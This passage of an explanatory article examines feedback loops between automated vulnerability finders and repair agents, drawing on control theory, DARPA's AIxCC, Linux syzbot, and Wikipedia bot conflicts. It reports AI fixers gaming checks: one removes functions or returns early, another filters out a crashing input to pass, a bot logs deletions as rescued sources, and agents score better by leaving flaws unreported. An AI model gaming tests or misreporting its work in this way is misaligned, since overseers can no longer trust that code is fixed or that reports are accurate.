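# Automated attack and repair agents acting on each other: how the feedback can become unstable

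## What are automated finders and fixers, and how do they form a loop?

Automated vulnerability discovery and repair means using software to find and fix security flaws in other programs. Discovery was automated first. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests open-source projects, started in 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) credits it with finding tens of thousands of bugs. Repair stayed mostly manual until large language models could write usable patches. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer tools that look for flaws and propose fixes.

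When one agent searches code that another has repaired, and its reports trigger the next repairs, the two form a feedback loop. The loop can go wrong even if each agent works as designed. For example, two housemates who share a thermostat can keep making their flat too hot and then too cold if each reacts to a temperature the other chose an hour ago, even though each adjustment is reasonable.

A *finder* is an automated agent that searches for flaws and reports them as *findings*. It may work for the software's owner or for an attacker. A *fixer* is an automated agent that changes code or configuration in response to a finding. An *oracle* decides whether a repair is correct. It can be a test suite, a check that the program no longer crashes, a proof checker or a human reviewer.

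### One flaw, step by step

Shadowsocks-libev is a small program that relays internet traffic. The version that DARPA, the US military's research agency, used in a 2025 competition had five memory errors in one large function, which parses JSON text. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of that competition, describes the five as the same mistake at different lines, where the code goes past the end of a block of memory. Suppose a finder and a fixer work on this program.

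The finder runs first. Many finders are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watch for a crash. Others use a language model to search the source code for suspicious passages. Both kinds output a finding, which in this example is that the parser overruns its memory at a certain line.

Findings can be wrong, so the next step is to produce a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that triggers the flaw and so shows that it is real. For the parser, this would be malformed JSON that makes it crash. A fuzzer already has the input that caused the crash, but an agent that reasons from source code has to construct one. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) reports that CodeMender, a security agent from Google DeepMind, writes an attack and runs it in an isolated environment before it attempts a repair.

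The fixer reads the finder's output and the source code. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixer that ran in the DARPA competition. A coordinator receives the crash and passes it to a worker, which tries several language-model agents in turn until one produces a patch. The developers set the order in advance because some agents were quick but tended to "repair" a function by removing it or making it return early.

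The oracle then usually checks that the patched program compiles, that the proof no longer crashes it and that its existing tests still pass. If a check fails, the result goes back to the fixer for another attempt, forming a small loop inside the large one. Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes *plausible* and distinguish this from *correct*, since a patch can pass by hiding the symptom. CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, describes a closely related mistake, "patch the exploit", in which the fix blocks one route to the flaw and leaves the others open.

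How much a passing grade is worth depends on how hard the oracle looks. Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security agents, rank the checking of fixes in five levels:

1. Confirm that the program still runs.
2. Re-run the original attack.
3. Run full regression tests, which look for broken functions.
4. Fuzz or scan the patched program for vulnerabilities.
5. Check the root cause and the whole class of related flaws.

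A patch that corrects one of the parser's five lines could easily pass the third level. Crash checks also miss flaws that never cause a crash, such as one that shows a customer someone else's invoice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about such flaws, which rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Once the patch has passed, a person or a program merges it into the codebase and ships it to the machines that run the software. The finder then searches the code again, including the fixer's changes. If the patch covered only one line, the finder will probably hit the next of the five errors and report it. Kim and colleagues' system first tests such a crash against the patches it has already stored. If one of them stops the crash, the system drops the report as a duplicate. Otherwise, the crash becomes a new repair task and the cycle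 starts over.

### Gain, delay and rollback

Gain and delay describe how the loop behaves. *Gain* is how strongly an agent reacts to a given signal. When someone under a cold shower turns the tap towards hot, gain is how far they turn it for a given chill. *Delay* is the time between a change in the system and an agent's response to it. In the shower, this is mostly the time the water takes to travel through the pipe. With high gain and a long delay, the bather makes the water too hot, then too cold.

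A fixer's gain is how much code it changes in response to one report. A low-gain fixer edits the reported line, while a high-gain fixer changes the whole function. Zhang and colleagues found that three systems in the competition patched errors in the JSON parser for which they had no proof, and that some had recognised the pattern and repaired every instance together. The strong reaction was right in that case, but the same reaction to a false finding would rewrite a lot of correct code. A finder's gain is how much new searching it does in response to each code change.

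Part of the delay is machine time. One competition system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and on Wireshark, a program of 4.9 million lines, the build alone took most of that. Human review usually adds more. Vendors compete to shorten the total. SC Media's *Harness launches AI agents to find and fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a company that wants to cut the time between discovering a flaw and deploying a fix from weeks to hours. During a long delay, the code may also change while the fixer is working, so that the fixer acts on *stale evidence*, a report about an earlier version of the code than the one it is changing.

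A *rollback* reverses a change to software by restoring an earlier version. Operators do this when a new version causes problems. If the new version contained a security patch, the rollback also restores the flaw that the patch fixed, and the finder can report it again.

### One owner or two

Some loops run inside a single organisation. In Google's AI Threat Defense product, one agent attacks a customer's applications to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and another directs CodeMender to write the patch. The same customer controls both agents, so it can pass the proof directly from one to the other, keep a common log, slow either agent down or switch both off.

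A loop between a defender and an attacker has no such owner. The attacker's finder does not report flaws to the defender, so the defender learns of them from its own finder or from an attack. Meanwhile, the attacker studies whatever code or product the defender ships, including repairs. The defender can lower the gain of its own agents and lengthen its own delays, but it cannot control the attacker's. Remedies that work inside one company may therefore do little here, or may even help the attacker if they slow only the defender.

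### A competition with no people in the loop

The clearest case of finders and fixers running without people is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), held from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to the agency's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the finalists' code. The seven finalists, out of 42 entrants, each built a system that combined a finder with a fixer. The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects derived from real open-source C and Java software, and 48 of those projects counted towards the score. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language-model credits. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

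The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that took second place. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers locked each team out of its own servers when the round opened. When the main scheduler of one system, Lacrosse, ran out of memory, nobody could restart it, and the system's entire output for the week was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Two stronger systems stalled partway through, probably because Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to such breakdowns.

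A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Both values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so teams earned more by submitting earlier. Teams could also win or lose up to 7 points by declaring which proof, patch and outside report belonged together.

The organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs for two reasons. First, in the semifinal a team had needed its own proof before it could score a patch, which handicapped systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. Second, a fixer given one crashing input can score well by filtering out that input. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains the change as an incentive to repair the root cause instead.

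In an example from DARPA's guide, four teams and the organisers submit ten proofs between them, and five of the ten trigger the same flaw. Team A found one of those five, but to score, its patch has to stop all five crashes, including four that its system never saw. This made the contest slightly adversarial, because a team's proofs could defeat a rival's patch and so lower the rival's accuracy, as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out.

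Accuracy mattered because it scaled everything else. For each project the organisers computed the share $r$ of a team's submissions that were accurate, and multiplied the team's points on that project by

$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

If nine in ten of a team's submissions are accurate, the multiplier is 0.9999 and the team loses almost nothing. At one in two it loses about 6%, and at one in four about 32%. Inaccurate submissions included proofs that did not reproduce a crash, patches that failed to apply or build, patches that repaired no known flaw, and surplus patches for a flaw the team had already fixed. A patch that built but failed the functional tests did not count against the team, on the grounds that developers normally revise a patch after seeing test results.

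The penalty for inaccuracy was small, since a system could be wrong half the time on a project and keep 94% of its points, but it still decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty, lost 16.3 of them, and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's inaccuracy to bursts of invalid submissions on a few projects, which looks a lot like the effect of a gain set too high.

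The competition left much of the full loop untested, though. The organisers judged each patch separately against the original code, after the deadline. They deployed none of the patches, and no finder searched a codebase that had accumulated a week of automated repairs. In two-thirds of the scored projects, the systems had to examine a fresh change to the code, but the organisers had supplied those changes. Two of the systems, Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish, came closest to closing the loop by briefly fuzzing their own patched programs before submitting. AIxCC showed that machines can get from finding to tested patch by themselves for days on end, but it did not test what happens when they repeat the cycle on code that already contains their repairs.

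### Pipelines with a human gate

Most working pipelines have a *human gate*, a point where a person must approve the work before it proceeds. Syzbot, Google's automated tester for the Linux kernel, is a good example because its finder is so much faster than its gate. Nogikh (2026), in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*, reports around 1,500 new findings a year. The fixer is recent, and Vyukov (2026) announced the software behind it in February 2026, in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*. Its agents can browse and edit the kernel's source, build the kernel and re-run the input that triggered a bug.

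Syzbot sends each draft patch to a moderation list. Reviewers reply in ordinary English, and the agent answers their questions and revises the patch. The patch reaches the public mailing lists, where kernel developers discuss it, only if a reviewer sends it on rather than rejecting it. Sending it on attaches the reviewer's sign-off, so a named person is accountable for the change. By early August 2026, kernel developers had merged 9 of these patches, and another 4 were approved and waiting. That is few compared with 1,500 findings a year, though Nogikh describes the system as a proof of concept, and many more patches were under review.

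The kernel also has an automated reviewer, Sashiko, which reads every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists (Gushchin, 2026, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*). Gushchin tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that human reviewers had missed, and it found 53% of them. False alarms are harder to measure, but Gushchin checked reviews by hand and had the impression that Sashiko is rarely badly wrong, though it can nitpick. It can only comment on patches, not block or merge them. Still, a syzbot patch that reaches the main list should also get a Sashiko review, so one automated system would have found the flaw, a second written the repair and a third reviewed it. People still act between these steps, so the loop is not closed.

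Google's pipeline for other open-source projects is closer to a closed loop. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has been able to pass a crash and the surrounding code directly to CodeMender, which writes and tests a patch. Google engineers review each patch before the project's maintainers see it, but Kilian and Ingram call that review "a temporary measure during this beta phase". Without that review, the maintainers would still decide whether to accept the patch.

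CodeMender has also moved from research to product. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports that its research phase produced 72 fixes that open-source projects accepted, all under human oversight. In the commercial version, developers review and approve every patch before it enters their code. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* lists separate commands to find, verify and fix. A customer could presumably chain these in a script, so whether a person reviews each patch probably depends on the customer's habits as well as on Google's design.

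The other large vendors' tools also find flaws and propose fixes, but by the accounts cited here, none merges or deploys a security fix on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* presented an agent in October 2025 that finds flaws, validates them and helps to fix them. OpenAI renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, and its cloud version now examines new commits and prepares fixes for review (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits*). Anthropic's Claude Security detects flaws in proposed changes and recommends remedies (Smith, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Anthropic Wants AI Guarding the Merge*). Harness, the company that wants fixes out within hours, chains a finder, an agent that picks out the exploitable findings, and a fixer, then asks for a developer's approval.

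GitHub may now let an approval from Copilot, its AI assistant, count towards merging a change. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026) reports this, but the article is AI-generated and so a weak source. If the report is right, a project could accept a model's approval where it used to need a person's. That would remove some human review, but it is still some way short of a finder and a fixer that deploy to live systems unsupervised.

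### Three ways the loop can fail

Repairs may never settle if each patch introduces or uncovers another flaw that the next search finds. The code then keeps moving between states, such as patched and unpatched.

Automatic reversals may set off more reversals. For example, if a monitor rolls back a bad patch, components that had come to depend on the patch start to fail, and their monitors then roll those components back too.

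The finder may stop reporting flaws even though some remain in the code. This can happen if the finder and the fixer share a blind spot, or if both score better when a flaw goes unreported. The number of open findings will then fall, making the code appear to be getting safer.

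## When does a loop between two automated systems become unstable?

An agent that corrects errors can keep a system swinging instead of bringing it to rest. Engineers studied this problem in control theory, the mathematics of systems that measure an error and act to reduce it, long before repair agents existed. A loop is *stable* if it returns to rest after a disturbance and *unstable* if the disturbance grows. On the border between the two, the loop keeps swinging by the same amount. Gain and delay largely determine which case occurs, and a single agent is enough to show why.

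### One agent with old information

Suppose a web service rejects uploads above a certain size because very large files can crash its parser. The right limit is 100 kilobytes, though neither the agents nor their owner knows this. At a limit of 90 the filter is too strict, and users complain that it blocks legitimate files. At 110 it is too lax, and a finder can get a crashing file through. Let $x$ be the number of kilobytes by which the filter is too strict, so that a negative $x$ means it is too lax. Once per cycle a fixer corrects a fraction $k$ of the error, using reports that describe the filter as it was $d$ cycles ago:

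$$x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

Let $k$ be the gain and $d$ the delay. Without a delay, each cycle multiplies the error by $1-k$. At $k = 0.5$ the error halves, and at $k = 1$ it vanishes in one step. At $k = 1.5$ the fixer overshoots, but the new error is half the size of the old one, so the filter still settles. Each overshoot exceeds the error it was correcting only when $k$ is above 2.

With a delay of one cycle, the fixer has a much smaller range of corrections that keep the loop stable. The table shows a filter that has been 10 kilobytes too strict for two cycles when the fixer starts work.

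| Cycle | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −10 | −25.5 |

The middle column shows the problem most clearly. At cycle 1 the filter is exactly right, but the fixer is still reading complaints from cycle 0, so it loosens the filter by another 10 kilobytes. By the time this error shows up in its reports, the filter has been too lax for two cycles. With current reports, the same gain would have corrected the original error in one step.

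For any delay, the loop is stable when

$$0 < k < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right)$$

which gives a limit of 2 for $d = 0$, 1 for $d = 1$ and about 0.62 for $d = 2$. A fixer that corrects 70% of each reported error is therefore stable with a delay of one cycle and unstable with a delay of two. Levin and May (1976), in *A note on difference-delay equations*, published an equivalent condition in a journal of population biology.

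The limit on $k$ can be derived from solutions of the form $x(t) = z^t$, which turn the equation into $z^d(z-1) = -k$. At the border of stability $z$ has size 1, so $z = e^{i\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle the oscillation advances in each cycle. The size of $z - 1$ is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, which must equal $k$. The angle of the left-hand side is $d\theta + \theta/2 + \pi/2$, which must equal $\pi$, the angle of $-k$. So $\theta = \pi/(2d+1)$, and substituting this into $k = 2\sin(\theta/2)$ gives the limit. A full oscillation at the border takes $2\pi/\theta = 4d + 2$ cycles, which is six for $d = 1$, as in the middle column. An engineer who sees a steady oscillation with a period of ten cycles could reasonably suspect a delay of two cycles.

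The delay $d$ is measured in cycles, so it rises when an agent acts more often but its test results arrive no sooner. Suppose the results take two hours. A fixer that acts every hour has $d = 2$ and a gain limit of 0.62. If its owner makes it act every ten minutes, $d$ rises to 12 and the limit falls to about 0.13. A gain of 0.5, which was safe at the slower rate, is now far too high. Vendors that shorten the time between finding and fix therefore help stability only if the test results also arrive sooner.

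These results are exact only for an equation in which every response is proportional to the error, but they often carry over to small disturbances in more complicated systems. *Stability Region for Logistic Difference Equations* (2015) applies the same limit to a population whose growth depends on how crowded it was some generations earlier, where a longer delay alone can make a stable population unstable.

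### Two agents that are each stable alone

Now let the finder adjust itself as well. Let $y$ be how far its search effort is above the normal level. Left alone, each agent halves its own deviation every cycle, so each is comfortably stable. But they also respond to each other. When the finder searches harder it finds more crashing files, and the fixer tightens the filter. When the filter is stricter, fewer attacks get through, and the finder cuts back its search. If both responses have strength 1, the pair follows

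$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t+1) \\ y(t+1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x(t) \\ y(t) \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix, which describe how it stretches and turns the pair each cycle, are $0.5 \pm i$. Their magnitude is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$, so the pair moves about 12% further from rest every cycle. If the filter starts 10 kilobytes too strict and the finder starts at its normal effort, the filter's error in successive cycles is 10, 5, −7.5, −13.8, −4.4, 12.8 and 18.3 kilobytes, even though testing each agent alone would find no fault.

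More generally, if the fixer responds to the finder with strength $p$ and the finder responds to the fixer with strength $q$, the eigenvalues have size $\sqrt{0.25 + pq}$, and the pair is stable when $pq$ is below 0.75. Because stability depends only on this product, a defender can stabilize the loop without changing the finder. Halving the fixer's response, for example, lowers the product from 1 to 0.5. But if an attacker controls the finder, they can undo this by doubling the finder's response.

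The direction of the responses also matters. Suppose the finder reacts to a stricter filter by searching harder, perhaps because its owner rewards it for a steady supply of crashes. The −1 in the matrix becomes +1, and the largest eigenvalue becomes 1.5. The filter's strictness and the search's intensity then stop swinging and each grow by about 50% per cycle until one of them hits a limit.

### Opponents that adapt to each other

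In the matrix above, each agent also moved halfway back to rest by itself. Two opponents may have no such tendency, since each adjusts only to improve its own score. Suppose a defender divides its checks between web forms and file uploads, and an attacker divides its attempts between the same two routes. Let $x$ now be how far the defender's checks lean towards forms, and $y$ how far the attacker's attempts lean towards uploads. The attacker does well when $x$ and $y$ are both positive or both negative, because it is then favouring the route that the defender checks less. A simple score for the attacker is therefore $f(x,y) = xy$, which the attacker tries to raise and the defender tries to lower. At $x = y = 0$ both sides split their effort evenly, and neither can gain by shifting alone.

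In gradient training, each side repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its score fastest. With step size $\eta$, the steps are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the even split by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is above 1 for every step size. At $\eta = 0.1$, a step adds only 0.5%, but the pair circles the even split in about 63 steps and ends each lap about 37% further out. At $\eta = 0.01$, a lap adds about 3%. A low enough gain always made the single fixer safe, but a smaller step size only slows this pair's movement away from the even split.

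If the two sides take turns, so that the attacker responds to the defender's latest position, the circling continues but no longer grows, as long as $\eta$ is below 2. Pulling each side back towards the even split works better. With $\eta = 0.1$, shrinking each side's lean by 1% per step is enough to bring the multiplier down to about 0.995.

Developers who train a finder and a fixer against each other could run into this, as could two owners who each retune an agent after seeing what the other's agent did last week. The score $xy$ is about the simplest that shows the effect, and it doesn't prove that any particular pair of agents will circle. But the defender in this example improves its score against the attacker's current position at every step and ends up no safer, which is a good reason not to treat steady improvement against the latest opponent as progress.

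### Two energy savers in one server farm

Real software has gone wrong in similar ways. Heo, Henriksson and colleagues (2007), in *Integrating Adaptive Components*, combined two energy-saving policies on a farm of 17 web servers running a standard e-commerce benchmark. One policy switched off machines the farm did not need, and the other slowed the processors of the machines that stayed on. Each policy saved energy by itself, but they conflicted when they ran together, and energy consumption rose.

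Both policies were adjusting the time that requests took. Slower processors probably lengthened the wait, which led the first policy to switch on more machines. The extra machines shortened the wait, and the second policy slowed the processors again. The farm would then have drifted towards running many slow machines where a few fast ones would have been enough.

To predict such clashes, Heo and colleagues draw an adaptation graph, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second. The arrow gets a plus if both move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop gives the loop's sign. A negative loop counteracts a disturbance, and a positive loop reinforces it.

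Abdelzaher (2008), in *Energy Management and Adaptive Behavior*, gives an example of a positive loop that appears only when two policies run together. One policy slows a web server's processor when the server has little to do. The other admits fewer requests when responses become slow. Each policy is a sensible negative loop on its own. But on a quiet server, the slower processor lengthens the response time, so the second policy admits fewer requests. The server then has even less to do, so the first policy slows the processor further. Two of the four arrows around this loop are negative, so the product of the signs is positive, and the server handles less and less traffic.

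The server farm's combined loop stayed negative, yet Abdelzaher labels it "potentially unstable". The finder and fixer with growing swings also form a negative loop, because one response has a plus sign and the other a minus sign. An engineer can therefore use an adaptation graph to detect runaway growth, but also needs the gains and delays to rule out overshoot.

Heo and colleagues replaced the two policies with one shared module, which measures which part of the farm is most overloaded or most idle, then chooses the number of machines and their speed together. This cut energy use by more than 50% when traffic was not high, and kept response times acceptable. A company that owns both a finder and a fixer could do something similar. AdaptGuard, a later tool by Heo and Abdelzaher, monitors a system for signs of instability without needing a model of it. It tries to identify the runaway loop,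 then disconnects it and switches to cautious fixed settings. In tests with injected faults, it could anticipate instability. A defender facing an attacker could at least disconnect its own side this way.

Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, collects cases where software misbehaved in ways that were hard to predict from its parts. Mogul expected more of them as systems grew larger and more connected. Rushby notes in *Emergent Misbehavior* that the examples come mostly from operating systems and networks, and mostly involve lost performance or unfairness rather than outright failure. Rushby also suspects that "unexpected" describes them better than "emergent", and the server farm fits that view because an adaptation graph predicted its trouble. The collection is good evidence that interacting programs misbehave, but it doesn't show how often, and slow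 service is a milder harm than a reopened security flaw.

### A damping rule for internet routes

Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. If a link keeps failing and recovering, the route through it keeps disappearing and reappearing, which engineers call *flapping*. Each change can make routers elsewhere switch to new paths and send out more updates, so one bad link can create work across much of the network. Engineers added a rule to prevent this oscillation, but the rule caused delays of its own.

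Route flap damping makes a router temporarily ignore a route that has changed too often in a short time. A timer determines when the router may use the route again. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) says the method aims to reduce processing load and prevent sustained oscillation without loss of speed for routes that generally behave well.

The rule did not fully achieve the last of these. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, a 2002 paper by Mao, Govindan and colleagues, showed that damping can greatly lengthen the time that fairly stable routes take to settle after a change. This is partly because routers try alternative paths when a route disappears, and each attempt produces another update. A single failure can therefore produce enough updates that a distant router treats the route as flapping and suppresses it.

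Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that this false suppression accounted for only 30% of the delay after a single flap. They also found that the timers on different routers interfered with one another. Routers suppress and restore a route at different times, which changes how many updates their neighbours receive and so affects the neighbours' own damping. Damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. Pei and colleagues proposed telling routers the root cause of each change, which would address both problems.

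Poor settings made things worse. AfNOG's *Route Flap Damping History*, from the African network operators' group, describes the equipment makers' default values as too severe and adds that many internet providers simply switched them on. A project that told its fixer to ignore any file with many recent changes could make the same mistake. The rule would calm an oscillation, but it would also delay the repair of a real flaw in a file that developers were editing.

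### Did Wikipedia's bots fight?

Wikipedia's bots are a closer match for finders and fixers, because they look for faults in shared text and change it without asking for approval each time. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues studied every edit to 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They counted *reverts*, edits that undo another editor's work by restoring an earlier version. Over those ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The average was 24 for German bots and 185 for Portuguese ones.

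Some of the exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues called them sterile "fights" between bots designed to be helpful, and blamed a lack of coordination between bot owners. They noted that bots make far more edits than people do and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts, so the totals don't show that bots are more prone to conflict. Most of the reverts involved links between language editions, a job that largely moved to a central database in 2013, and they thought the conflict had probably ended.

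Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed that most reverts between Wikipedia bots were conflict. They examined 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another in an article, across seven languages. In 93.9% of them, the reverted bot never reverted back. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. About 96% belonged to two kinds of upkeep, repairing redirects and maintaining links between languages.

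One of the supposed fights began in February 2009, when an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that redirected readers there. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the redirect back. The two bots ran the same code, and each was updating the redirect to match the article's new title, but a program that counts reverts will record that DarknessBot undid Xqbot's work.

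Geiger and Halfaker put the share of real conflict at no more than 4%, and at about 0.5% under some further assumptions. Both had worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, so they knew its customs well but were perhaps inclined to think well of its rules. However, they published their data and code, and they based their classification on what each bot was doing rather than on a bare count. Theirs is the better evidence on how often bots fought. Newcomb and Mangane reached a similar result in a small follow-up, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, which looked at four busy bots in January 2019 and found malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

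The conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker did confirm closely resemble the loops described above. In one, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot, which cleaned up link formatting every month or two, shortened them, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The cycle continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, before anyone noticed. Mathbot's developer then fixed it.

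A faster case began in July 2016 with a bug in CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archive links to references whose web pages had disappeared. It started deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, restored the text, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times in total across 15 pages. CyberBot II still logged each deletion as a rescued source, so a monitor that relied on the log would have missed the fault. Several editors complained, and the developer switched the bot off and repaired it.

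Outdated instructions caused another loop. In 2009 Wikipedians decided to rename a category of Super Nintendo games, and an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles. The administrator forgot to remove an old redirect that RussBot followed, so RussBot moved the articles back and Cydebot moved them again.

The dispute shows that counting reversals will greatly overstate oscillation between a finder and a fixer, because many reversals are routine. Quick, repeated reversals by the same pair on the same item are a much better sign. The confirmed conflicts mostly played out within minutes to a day, while the routine reversals mostly came months or years after the original edit.

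Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. This is reassuring about Wikipedia, where a committee approves each bot's task in advance, every bot has a named operator, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. But attackers' agents are not subject to such rules, and nobody would read the output of a fully automated repair pipeline the way Wikipedia's editors read what bots do there.

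### Where the equations fail for code

Mathbot and FrescoBot kept reverting each other's edits to a link that had only two forms, long and short. Reducing the gain could not have stopped them, because there was no intermediate form that would have let them overshoot by less. The swing stayed the same size for two and a half years. Running FrescoBot half as often would have roughly halved the number of reverts, but the bots would have kept undoing each other's edits.

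The equations don't fit most program code, because they assume that an error has a size and that correcting half of it leaves the other half. A bounds check is either present or missing, and a patch with one wrong character can be as useless as no patch, so there is often no meaningful way to measure how far a program is from the correct version. Even for the upload filter, the equations hold only within limits. A filter can't be stricter than one that rejects everything, so the growing swings at $k = 1.2$ would eventually become a steady swing between blocking too much and blocking too little.

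If a finder and a fixer always respond in the same way to the same code, they must eventually reach a version that both leave alone, repeat a cycle of versions forever, or make the program grow without limit, because there are only finitely many programs below any given length. Agents built on language models are less predictable and may respond to the same report with a different patch the next time. That randomness can take them out of a cycle, but it can also lead them to change a version that was fine.

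Stability then depends on whether any version satisfies both agents, and on how likely they are to reach it and stay there. No such version existed for Mathbot and FrescoBot until a person changed the rules. The gain and delay equations remain useful for quantities outside the code that vary smoothly, such as filter thresholds, search effort and the number of findings waiting for repair. For the code itself, the relevant rates are how often a repair removes a flaw and how often it adds one.

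## Do repeated repairs settle, or do they keep creating new flaws?

Whether repeated revision makes code better or worse depends largely on two probabilities. A revision turns incorrect code into correct code with probability $\alpha$, and correct code into incorrect code with probability $\beta$, the *regression rate*. Benchmarks usually give a fixer broken code and count the repairs, so they measure something close to $\alpha$. The regression rate also matters in a loop that keeps revising the same code.

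### The ceiling on correct code

Suppose a company's fixer revises every one of its programs once per round, and a share $q_t$ of the programs is correct after round $t$. In the next round the fixer repairs a fraction $\alpha$ of the wrong programs and breaks a fraction $\beta$ of the correct ones:

$$q_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,q_t + \alpha\,(1-q_t)$$

The share stops changing when repairs and breakages cancel out, which happens when $\alpha(1-q) = \beta q$. Solving for $q$ gives the long-run share of correct code:

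$$q^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Subtracting $q^*$ from both sides of the first equation gives

$$q_{t+1} - q^* = (1-\alpha-\beta)(q_t - q^*)$$

so the gap between the current share and $q^*$ shrinks by the same factor every round, unless $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0 or both 1. If the share starts below $q^*$, revising raises it. If it starts above $q^*$, revising does harm on average, because there are so many correct programs to break and so few wrong ones to repair.

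Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured $\beta$ by giving a language model correct code and a test report, then checking whether its revision still worked. The model broke 4 of 135 correct programs when the report described the current code, and 34 of 135 when it got stale evidence, a report on an earlier, wrong version. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the ceiling is $0.5/(0.5+0.03)$, or 94%, with current evidence and $0.5/(0.5+0.25)$, or 67%, with stale evidence. The table starts from a set of programs that are all wrong.

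| Rounds of revision | Correct, current evidence | Correct, stale evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 74% | 62% |
| 3 | 85% | 65% |
| 4 | 90% | 66% |
| Long run | 94% | 67% |

The two columns are identical after one round because the fixer has not yet had any correct code to break, so a short trial would not show the later difference.

If 90% of the programs were correct to begin with, perhaps because people wrote and reviewed them carefully, one round of revision with stale evidence would cut that to about 72%. The fixer would repair half of the 10% that were wrong but break a quarter of the 90% that were right.

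This assumes that the fixer revises every program. If an oracle could reliably identify the correct programs, the fixer could leave them alone and $\beta$ would no longer matter. The damage therefore depends on how often the loop revises correct code.

### Three forced revisions

Gao and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise 30 short Python functions with bugs from HumanEval, a public set of programming problems. The model had to revise each function three times in a row, even if it was already right. They did this five times per function for each of six kinds of evidence, which gave 900 sequences, or 150 for each kind. The model saw results from one set of tests, but a function counted as correct only if it also passed two further sets that the model never saw.

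With detailed, current test reports, the share of correct functions was 0.820 after the first revision, fell to 0.673 after the second, and recovered only to 0.693 after the third. The share that had been correct at some point kept rising, from 0.820 to 0.847 and then 0.853. Scoring the best version in each sequence would therefore have shown steady improvement, even though fewer functions were correct after the third revision than after the first.

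These shares imply that the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 functions that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were right, a regression rate of about 21%. The repair rate fell from 82% in the first revision to 15% in the second, presumably because the model had already fixed the easy functions. The formula for the ceiling treats $\alpha$ as constant, so it is probably too optimistic about later rounds, when mostly hard flaws remain.

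The share did not fall in the same way with other kinds of evidence. When the model received only the pass-or-fail result of the tests, the shares after the three revisions were 0.700, 0.700 and 0.720. With no evidence, they were 0.687, 0.687 and 0.707. The detailed reports produced the best first revision by a wide margin, and stopping there would have kept the gain.

### How an old report restored an old bug

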